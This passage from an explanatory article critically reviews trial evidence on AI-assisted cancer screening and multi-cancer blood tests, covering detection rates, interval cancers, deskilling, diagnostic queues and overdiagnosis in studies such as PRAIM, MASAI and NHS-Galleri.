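| Tagged normal | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 |
| Not tagged | 20,000 | 20,000 | 15 |

Radiologists find 5.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 7.6 without it, so AI appears to reduce detection by a third.

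Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with *propensity scores*. A mammogram's score, p, is the estimated probability that radiologists would read it with AI, given its tag and which radiologists were reading it. Mammograms in the AI group are weighted by 1 − p, and those in the control group by p. In the example, p is two-thirds for tagged mammograms, so each group has about 13,333 of them after weighting (40,000 × 1/3 in the AI group and 20,000 × 2/3 in the control group). Each group also has 10,000 untagged mammograms after weighting, and the detection rate is 6.5 per 1,000 in both.

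In the real data, the unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it. The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain, from about 8% to 17.6%. Adjusting for age, breast density and screening round as well did not change this estimate. In a simpler check limited to untagged mammograms, radiologists also found more cancers with AI (15.7 per 1,000) than without it (12.5 per 1,000).

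No such method can correct for reasons that are not included in the model. Among the untagged mammograms, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. The AI group may therefore have had slightly more cancers to find, and matching on the tag does not remove that difference. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists find more cancers with this software, but the size of the gain is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

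The additional cancers were mostly of the less dangerous kinds. Grade 1 is the least abnormal and grade 3 the most.

| Cancers found per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 | +68% (+30% to +117%) |
| All invasive cancer | 5.2 | 4.8 | +8% (−4% to +21%) |
| Invasive, grade 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | +30% (+1% to +68%) |
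| Invasive, grade 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −29% (−48% to −1%) |

Length bias and overdiagnosis would both produce a surplus of slow-growing disease like this. The fall in grade 3 cancers is harder to explain, since finding cancers earlier should not reduce the number of any kind found on the day of the screen. It may be due to chance or to a remaining difference between the groups. Radiologists using AI may also have missed some. In mammograms that the software tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 with AI and 2.3 without it, but this comparison includes only 45 cancers, so it is no more than a warning sign. In the AI viewer, they spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one left unclassified.

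If the AI is finding dangerous tumours earlier, interval cancers should become rarer and the next round of screening should find fewer advanced cancers. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vara, expect to know whether this has happened after two to three years of follow-up, but they already call for urgent efforts to include AI in screening guidelines.

### Effects on the doctors who use AI

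Using AI may also change how well doctors work when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after it, leaving out each centre's first 100 procedures with the system.

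| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists come to rely on the AI and concentrate less without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. If they are right, the problem may be attention more than skill, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades.

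A trial of AI in colonoscopy that began after endoscopists had started using AI would have covered only the last two rows of the table and shown an apparent gain of 2.9 points from AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some published gains may have arisen this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, answers that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial had used AI before.

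Zhou's main concern is that the patients may have differed between the two periods. She also notes that the study did not record withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time on each patient, and people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas.

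The results with the AI switched on give another reason to suspect that a change in patients or workload lowered detection. In a randomised trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by about 20%. If patients and skills had not changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Loss of skill could explain this shortfall only if it also affected endoscopists while they were using the AI, which is possible. A change in patients or workload would lower detection both with and without AI.

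It is also unclear whether the missed growths were dangerous. Endoscopists found 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

In Japan, by contrast, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI continued to improve over three years of AI use. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy* that describes their study, also reports that endoscopists found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. However, the study was observational, and experienced endoscopists seldom miss half of all invasive cancers, so a difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation.

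Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials to separate these explanations. The same endoscopists could work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order, and researchers would measure their unaided detection after each.

### Effects on other patients

Following up each flag from a new test also uses scanners, specialists and biopsy appointments that other patients need. The best evidence of this comes from NHS-Galleri, a trial of a blood test that looks for DNA from many kinds of cancer. More than 142,000 people in eight of England's 21 cancer regions joined. *Clinical referral to the NHS following multi-cancer early detection test results* (Lowenhoff, Dolly and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial sent participants who were flagged into the NHS's existing urgent pathways for suspected cancer, where they joined the same queues as everyone else.

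In *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial*, Mann, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND examined whether waits in those regions grew longer. They counted a diagnosis as delayed if a patient referred for suspected cancer waited more than 28 days for an answer. They focused on lung, head and neck, and upper digestive cancers, for which they had records of almost 1.9 million referrals across England.

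| Share of patients with a delayed diagnosis | Six months before the trial | First six months of the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight participating regions | 28.6% | 29.6% | +1.0 points |
| Thirteen other regions | 28.9% | 26.3% | −2.6 points |

A *difference-in-differences* analysis subtracts one change from the other. The change in the other regions is probably what would have happened without the trial, so the trial appears to have added 3.6 percentage points. The adjusted estimate was 3.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.0). It was 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after the first year.

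In *AI might get you a quicker diagnosis*, Ranji attributes the delays to fixed capacity. Positive blood tests lead to more referrals, but the number of CT scanners and lung specialists stays the same. Suppose a region's clinics can investigate 1,000 patients a week and doctors refer 990. If a new test raises referrals to 1,020, the queue grows by 20 people a week. After six months it is 520 people longer, and every new patient waits about half a week more, including those who never took the test. The wait keeps growing until the clinics expand or referrals fall.

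Mann and colleagues found that referrals rose in the participating regions by 23.8 more per 100,000 people in the first six months than would otherwise be expected. The trial's participants probably cannot account for the whole increase. If about 25 million people live in those regions, it amounts to roughly 6,000 referrals. Only about half of the participants took the test, so one in 12 of those tested would have needed a positive result, an implausibly high share for a test meant to raise few false alarms. The confidence interval is wide, however, and its lower end of 0.9 per 100,000 would mean only about 225 referrals. Publicity for the trial may have sent more people to their doctors, or the regions may have recovered differently from the pandemic. The comparison assumes that delays would otherwise have changed equally in both groups of regions, and six months of earlier data are a weak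 test of that assumption.

GRAIL, which makes the test, had already said that diagnosis becomes faster as doctors gain experience with it, according to the trade magazine CLP. This is consistent with the effect fading after a year, but it does not show that the early delays were harmless. A response to comments on the RAND study appeared in September 2026.

Ranji fears that AI used for diagnosis could lengthen queues in the same way. A detector that raises as many false alarms as REDMOD would add an especially large number of patients to them.

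Delays of this kind could also distort a trial. If people in the control group waited longer because of the trial, their cancers might be more advanced at diagnosis, which would make the test look better. Mann and colleagues think the increase was too modest to have materially affected the findings of NHS-Galleri, which reported fewer of the most advanced cancers but no reduction in late-stage cancers overall. A delay that affected both groups equally would be harder to notice, because it would not appear in a comparison between them. To measure it, researchers would have to randomly assign whole regions to use the test or not.

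## Randomised trials that count detected and missed cases

Randomisation prevents radiologists from steering the easy mammograms towards the AI, as they could in PRAIM. The first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening was MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which Kristina Lång and colleagues ran at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups just after their mammograms. Neither the women nor the staff taking the images knew which group a woman was in. Only 172 women declined to take part, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally come for screening.

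In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for mammograms scoring 8 or more they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the image without them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, so that they would miss fewer cancers when scores were high and raise fewer false alarms when scores were low.

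Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report what happened at screening:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. They found 76 more cancers while recalling only 83 more women, so a lower recall threshold cannot explain the gain. These results are far better than those of early computer-aided detection at Fenton's seven centres, which mainly raised recalls.

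MASAI did not test whether the AI detects what radiologists cannot, because a radiologist made every decision to recall a woman. Radiologists could probably recognise the additional cancers once the score or a mark had drawn attention to them. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but among the first 80,000 participants they recalled only 189 of 490 such women. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. Following the other 301 women would be a better test of superhuman detection, because the radiologists disagreed with the AI about them.

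### Counting the cancers that screening missed

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, a paper on another Swedish trial, reports that these make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive. It explains that screening misses them because some grow quickly, some are invisible on a mammogram, and radiologists overlook others.

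The interval cancer rate is a much better outcome measure than the number of cancers found, because finding harmless tumours cannot reduce it. If the rate falls, screening must have caught some tumours that would otherwise have caused symptoms within about two years. A lower rate does not prove that earlier treatment helped the patients.

No reader of mammograms could prevent all interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, close to what Subelack and colleagues found in Switzerland. Updating an AI model can also raise its scores for cancers that radiologists already find without raising them for interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest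 score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before.

Only one radiologist read most mammograms in the AI group, so Lång and colleagues first had to rule out a large increase in missed cancers. They designed MASAI as a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, reasoning that a small increase might be acceptable if it saved radiologists' time.

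*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 and 93 cancers respectively. The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is just below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so the AI group was non-inferior.

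The researchers' secondary hypothesis was that AI reduced interval cancers. Showing this would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1, but it extends well above 1. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of almost a fifth. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

Much of the coverage nevertheless treated the 12% fall as established. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, although the headline wrongly reported an increase. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, reported "significant decreases". Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold for AI screening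 in general.

A 12% reduction would be worth having, but at the Swedish rates, a trial would need about 580,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. England began a trial in November 2026 that is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the trial splits them equally between AI and ordinary reading, and the Swedish rates apply, it would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting such a reduction. That chance would be higher if researchers counted interval cancers over England's usual three years between screens.

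Gommers and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group. They calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers, so finding harmless tumours also raises it. If the AI group had found 76 more tumours than the control group, all of them harmless, and had the same 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the reported rise would therefore have occurred with no reduction in missed cancers.

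### Where the extra cancers came from

The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening than the control group, but only 11 fewer in the interval before the next screen. In total it had 65 more diagnoses, 420 against 355, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 120 for the difference. The AI group may by chance have started with somewhat more cancers, which would explain part of the surplus. The rest must be cancers that AI found earlier than later screening rounds would have, or cancers that would never have been diagnosed without it.

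The types of cancer give some indication of which explanation is right. *Luminal A* is a hormone-sensitive type of invasive breast cancer with a better outlook than the others. Combining the figures of Hernström and colleagues with those of Gommers and colleagues gives the following counts, with the AI group first in each pair:

| Type of cancer | Found at screening | Interval cancers | Both together | Surplus with AI |
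|---|---|---|---|---|
| In situ | 68 and 45 | 7 and 4 | 75 and 49 | 26 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 and 140 | 32 and 30 | 204 and 170 | 34 |
| Invasive, more aggressive types | 98 and 77 | 43 and 59 | 141 and 136 | 5 |
| All | 338 and 262 | 82 and 93 | 420 and 355 | 65 |

Among the aggressive types, radiologists using AI found 21 more cancers at screening, and 16 fewer appeared afterwards as interval cancers (43 against 59). The total number of aggressive cancers was therefore almost the same in both groups, as expected if AI found the same dangerous cancers sooner. This is the most encouraging result in the trial. However, Gommers and colleagues did not test the difference in aggressive interval cancers statistically, and a rough calculation puts the ratio of 43 to 59 anywhere between half and slightly above one.

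The other types account for 60 of the 65 surplus diagnoses. Radiologists found 55 more of them at screening with AI, without a corresponding fall in interval cancers. Either overdiagnosis or long lead times would produce this pattern, so the table is not enough to distinguish between them. Lead times would be long if many of these cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms or shown up on an ordinary mammogram several years later.

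Hernström and colleagues consider the in situ results reassuring. Radiologists found three low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, in each group. Of the 21 additional ductal carcinomas in situ, 12 were high-grade, a type that often becomes invasive if untreated. But among invasive cancers, the number with the lowest grade rose the most, from 67 to 100, accounting for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers.

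Tumour size, however, suggests that the extra detections were not mainly overdiagnosis. AI hardly changed the number of invasive tumours of 2 to 10 mm, the range where one would expect a very sensitive detector to find harmless tumours. Most of the increase was in tumours of 11 to 20 mm, which rose from 79 to 124. There were 82 tumours larger than 20 mm with AI and 96 without it, counting both screen-detected and interval cancers. This fits earlier detection, since finding harmless tumours cannot reduce the number of large ones, but chance could easily explain a difference of 14.

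A European panel is more confident. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, "suggesting a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". But an invasive cancer that would never have harmed the patient would also be small and confined to the breast. The aggressive types among the additional cancers are better evidence for the panel's view, and make it likely that at least part of the gain is real.

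### What the next screening round could show

If AI brought forward the diagnosis of the 65 surplus cancers, radiologists should later find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but not if those cancers were harmless and visible only with AI. Researchers test excess incidence in the same way, except that here both groups attend screening.

The test works only if radiologists read the next round in a suitable way. Suppose that they would find 262 cancers in the control group again if they worked without AI, that all lead times are exactly one round, and that no new harmless tumours arise:

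| How radiologists read the next round | What the 65 cancers were | Found in the AI group | Found in the control group | Surplus over both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI in both groups | Brought forward | 197 | 262 | 0 |
| Without AI in both groups | Harmless | 262 | 262 | 65 |
| With AI in both groups | Brought forward | 262 | 327 | 0 |
| With AI in both groups | Harmless | 262 | 327 | 0 |

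When both groups get AI in the next round, the control group catches up in the number of cancers detected, whether the extra cancers were dangerous or harmless. An evaluator might conclude from the lost surplus that there had been no overdiagnosis, when both groups had been overdiagnosed equally. This is a practical concern because many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lång, quoted by Lund University.

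Even if the next round used ordinary reading, the comparison would show only the overdiagnosis that AI adds. A harmless tumour that radiologists would have found two years later without AI would count as an earlier detection, even though treating it would not help the patient at either time. Some slow-growing tumours would also take more than one further round to appear in the control group.

Lång told Allegretto in early 2026 that the team planned to study the next screening round and the long-term rate of advanced cancers. The researchers are also running the AI on the control group's mammograms and reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in hindsight. These analyses could identify cancers that the AI flagged but two radiologists cleared, which the main comparison could not do.

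### Two trials with other kinds of scan

The same uncertainty arises when radiologists find more cancers without AI. In the German TOSYMA trial, nearly 100,000 women had either a standard mammogram or a 3D one, which combines X-rays from several angles. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) reports that screening found 71 invasive cancers per 10,000 women with 3D and 48 without it. Over the next two years, there were 14.2 invasive interval cancers per 10,000 women with 3D and 18.6 without it, but this 24% difference was not statistically significant. There was therefore roughly one fewer invasive interval cancer for every five extra invasive cancers found at screening. In MASAI, there were 14 fewer invasive interval cancers and 53 more invasive cancers found at screening, or about one fewer for every four extra. The German researchers also plan to analyse the next screening round.

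ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, comes closer to testing a superhuman detection claim. The researchers took women whose mammograms radiologists had called negative, used AI to select those at high risk of cancer, and offered a random subset of them an MRI. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the results for 1,315 women over 27 months. The main outcome was "early detection failure", meaning an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. It occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

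If the two groups were about equal in size, this means roughly 3 women against 17, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain, but its direction is much clearer than in MASAI. MRI also prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the women without it must have had at least that rate, which is about 11 times the rate in MASAI's control group. The periods and populations differ, but the gap is large enough to show that the AI extracted information about cancer from mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal.

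The program, AISmartDensity, estimates risk, so the signal may be a risk factor and not a tumour, as in Strand's earlier study. Density alone is probably not the explanation. The Dutch DENSE trial offered MRI only to women with extremely dense breasts and prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000. MRI detected the tumours in both trials, and it can also find harmless ones, which are not counted in early detection failure.

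### More growths found in the bowel

Researchers have tested AI in colonoscopy in far more randomised trials than AI in mammography. The software marks possible growths on the video while the endoscopist works. The usual outcome is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes an analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues (2024) that pooled 44 trials:

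| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Share of adenomas missed, in tandem trials | 16.1% | 35.3% |

In a tandem trial, each patient has two examinations in a row, and the second shows what the first missed. These trials are strong evidence that AI helps endoscopists find growths they would otherwise overlook, because endoscopists can remove each growth and send it to a pathologist. The two kinds of trial also give similar results. If endoscopists find 83.9% of adenomas with AI and 64.7% without it, the number found should rise by about 30%, and in the pooled trials it rose by 26%.

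The size of the gain depends on the software. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients and finds relative increases in the detection rate of 26% for ENDO-AID, 18% for CADEYE and 15% for GI Genius. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about deskilling, poorer detection in the control groups may account for part of these gains.

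Many of the additional adenomas are tiny. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, the trials found smaller or less consistent gains for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in 1,356 people at hospitals in Taiwan where endoscopists already found many adenomas. Detection with AI was non-inferior overall and rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. The increase came mainly from tiny adenomas. Because of these extra detections, some patients would have been due for another colonoscopy sooner under American guidelines.

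The detection rate does not depend on the size of the adenomas found. In a hypothetical example, AI raises the rate from 37% to 45% among 1,000 patients, so 80 more people learn that they have an adenoma. If each has one tiny growth with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming cancer in the next ten years, removing them would prevent 0.08 cancers on average. If each has an advanced adenoma with a 1 in 20 chance, removing them would prevent four. In both cases, the detection rate is 45% and 80 more people may need repeat colonoscopies.

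Doctors use the adenoma detection rate as a surrogate endpoint because patients whose endoscopists have higher rates go on to develop fewer bowel cancers. But those endoscopists may also clean and inspect the bowel more carefully, and so find more of the dangerous growths. An AI that mainly finds additional tiny adenomas could raise the rate as much but prevent fewer cancers.

### Why the guideline panels disagreed

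The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and the BMJ used the same evidence review for their 2025 guidelines on AI in colonoscopy. The AGA made no recommendation for or against its use, but The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the BMJ's panel recommended against it shortly afterwards.

Neither panel had good evidence about cancer. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for the number of bowel cancers, deaths from them, and cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy that should have prevented them. Since the panels shared the data, they must have disagreed about how to weigh it. The AGA's panel accepted the detection rate as an important surrogate and left the decision open. To recommend against AI, a panel has to decide that the known burden of more procedures outweighs a benefit that may be small or absent.

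Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the AGA guideline, said he was confident that AI would lead to more polyps removed and more colonoscopies, but less sure how much it would reduce colon cancer (Becker's ASC, *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*). The AGA still encourages doctors to start using the systems as they improve, and plans to update its guideline within one or two years as more evidence on patient outcomes appears.

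That evidence may take much longer. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, and their key outcomes were still detection and diagnostic accuracy. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, and AI prevents a fifth of those cancers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 70,000 patients in each group for ten years. The two groups together would have more than three times as many patients as the 48 pooled trials combined.

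## Randomised trials that follow stage at diagnosis and deaths

A few completed trials were large and long enough to count deaths from cancer. In some, survival or stage at diagnosis improved without the expected fall in deaths.

### When survival misled

The Mayo Lung Project, which the Mayo Clinic began in 1971, tested lung cancer screening in men aged 45 or over who smoked heavily. Doctors randomly assigned 4,618 men to a chest X-ray and a test of coughed-up mucus every four months for six years. They advised the other 4,593 to have both tests once a year but did not arrange these.

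| By 1983 | Screened every four months | Advice only |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 206 | 160 |
| Share that surgeons could remove | 46% | 32% |
| Five-year survival | 33% | 15% |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 122 | 115 |

Survival more than doubled in the screened group, but slightly more men in that group died of lung cancer. Screening also did not reduce the number of cancers that surgeons could not remove, which was about 110 in each group.

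The screened group had 46 more cancers, and the other group did not catch up after screening ended. Pamela Marcus and colleagues followed the men to the end of the 1990s and counted 585 lung cancers in the screened group and 500 in the other. By 1996, 337 men in the screened group and 303 in the other had died of lung cancer. Chance may have put more cancer-prone men in the screened group, which would have raised both its cancer count and its death count. But lead time is unlikely to explain a gap that lasted more than a decade after the last X-ray. *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar pattern across four early lung screening trials and names overdiagnosis as the main reason that diagnosis at an earlier stage did not lead to fewer deaths.

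Supporters of X-ray screening objected that about half the men in the comparison group had chest X-rays anyway, which could have hidden a benefit. A much larger American trial, PLCO, later randomised 154,901 people. Among those offered yearly X-rays, 1,213 died of lung cancer, compared with 1,230 of the others.

### When stage misled

In the Mayo trial, researchers could have reached the right conclusion years earlier by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. That method would have been less reliable in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS), which Menon and colleagues ran with 202,562 women past menopause. They assigned a quarter of the women to a yearly blood test, a quarter to a yearly ultrasound and half to no screening. Screening ended in 2011, and the researchers counted deaths until 2020.

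The blood test measured CA125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. A single reading is a poor guide because healthy women have different levels, so the UKCTOCS algorithm compared each woman's readings with her own earlier ones. If her level rose from 8 to 16 to 30 units over three years, she might have cancer even though 30 is below the usual cut-off of 35. A woman whose level had stayed at 40 for years probably did not have cancer.

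The algorithm compared how well two patterns fitted a woman's readings, one in which her level varied around a steady baseline and one in which it was steady at first and then began to climb. It then multiplied the odds of ovarian cancer at her age by a likelihood ratio, which measured how much better the climbing pattern fitted. If those odds were 1 to 3,000 and the climbing pattern fitted ten times better, her new odds were 1 to 300. Women at normal risk returned a year later, those at intermediate risk had another blood test after three months, and those at high risk had a blood test and an ultrasound scan within six weeks.

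The unscreened group was twice as large, so the table scales its numbers down to the size of the blood-test group.

| | Blood test (50,625 women) | No screening (scaled) | Change in rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I | 155 | 106 | +47.2% (+19.7% to +81.1%) |
| Stage II | 42 | 36 | +15.9% (−20.7% to +69.4%) |
| Stage III | 242 | 255 | −4.4% (−18.0% to +11.4%) |
| Stage IV | 78 | 104 | −24.5% (−41.8% to −2.0%) |
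| Deaths from the cancer | 296 | 309 | −4% (−17% to +10%) |

Chance could easily explain a difference of 13 deaths. The ultrasound group had no improvement in stage, yet it had 291 deaths, five fewer than the blood-test group.

The total number of cancers hardly changed, so overdiagnosis was not the problem in this trial. One reason for the disappointing result is that stage III cancers accounted for nearly two-thirds of deaths in the unscreened group, and the blood test barely reduced the number of stage III cancers. If each stage had remained as deadly as it was without screening, the shift in stage would have prevented only about 21 deaths, or 7%. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of that size, but the calculation shows that a 24.5% fall in stage IV cancer may prevent few deaths.

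Women whose cancers were found at an earlier stage because of screening also seem to have benefited less than the earlier stage suggested. In the blood-test group, 14.8% of women with stage I cancer died of it, compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group. Menon and colleagues think some of the cancers found at stage I were too aggressive for early treatment to cure.

*Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023) examines the most common and dangerous type of ovarian cancer. Among women with this type, screening reduced the share with advanced disease from 86% to 75%. Surgeons removed all visible cancer in 46% of the screened patients, against 30% of the unscreened. But about 90% of women with stage III disease died of it, whether or not screening had found it.

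The researchers' biological explanation is that these cancers often start in the fallopian tubes, and cells may escape into the abdomen while the original growth is still precancerous. If so, the critical point for treatment can pass before there is an invasive tumour for a test to find. Treatment may also have contributed, because the screened patients were no more likely to receive the recommended combination of chemotherapy drugs, and guidelines did not yet advise chemotherapy for all women with very early disease.

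Among the women diagnosed with this type, 21% of the screened group and 14% of the unscreened group had not died of it 18 years after joining the trial. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers found no detectable difference when they counted every woman in the trial. Menon and colleagues conclude that ovarian screening trials should not use stage or better surgery in place of deaths.

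The early results on deaths were more hopeful. After a median of 11 years, the blood test was estimated to have reduced deaths by 11%, and the gap seemed to be widening, so the researchers extended the trial to check. From 2015 onwards, the death rate was 5% higher in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### NHS-Galleri and the missing fall in late-stage cancer

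GRAIL's blood test, Galleri, measures chemical tags on DNA fragments that cells release into the blood. A machine-learning program trained on samples from people with and without cancer flags patterns that suggest cancer and predicts where in the body the cancer started. No doctor can read these patterns by eye, so comparing the test with experts would not be useful. The NHS-Galleri trial instead tested 71,122 people once a year for three years, and stored the blood of another 71,128 without testing it.

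The test detects a real signal. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors found cancer within a year in 937 of 1,801 people with a positive result, a positive predictive value of 52%. Specificity was 99.55%, but sensitivity was only 30.7%, because 2,114 other cancers appeared within a year of a negative result. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was 69, compared with 3.9 for REDMOD.

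Some of the "false" positives may have been early detections. In the first round, 303 people had a positive result but no cancer diagnosis within a year. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 54 of them during the next two rounds, and in 44 of those the test had correctly predicted the site. At the average rate for participants, about nine of the 303 would have been diagnosed in two years. People with a positive result were probably older than average and may have had more scans afterwards, but neither would easily explain the correct predictions of the site.

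The trial's main question was whether this detection reduced late-stage cancer, meaning stage III or IV, across 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. GRAIL's simulations had projected a fall of about 20%. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report 706 people with late-stage cancer in the tested group and 688 in the control group, a rate ratio of 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The projected fall lies well outside that interval. The separate stages show what happened:

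| The 12 main cancer types | Tested | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I or II | 647 | 559 | +88 |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | +73 |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | −53 |

The rate of stage IV cancer was 14% lower in the tested group, with a confidence interval from 26% lower to no difference. The trial's plan allowed formal tests of other outcomes only if the main one succeeded, so this result is suggestive at best.

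### Accounting for the extra cancers

Across all types of cancer, the numbers of people diagnosed were:

| How the cancer came to light | Tested | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galleri | 937 | 0 | +937 |
| Existing NHS screening | 236 | 290 | −54 |
| Symptoms or other routes | 2,464 | 3,110 | −646 |
| All | 3,637 | 3,400 | +237 |

Screening of either kind found 883 more cancers in the tested group than in the control group, and doctors found 646 fewer by other routes. The tested group therefore had 237 more cancers overall (rough 95% confidence interval 70 to 400). About three-quarters of the cancers that Galleri found seem to have replaced diagnoses that would have happened anyway before the count ended. The rest would have been diagnosed later or never, or reflect a chance difference between the groups.

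Lead time alone could explain the surplus. Galleri found 419, 261 and 257 cancers in its three rounds, and the researchers kept counting diagnoses for about 3.4, 2.4 and 1.4 years after each. If lead times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1.7 years, and no one was overdiagnosed, about 237 comparable cancers in the control group would still have been undiagnosed when counting ended. With a mean of one year, the number would be about 100, and overdiagnosis or chance would have to explain the rest of the surplus.

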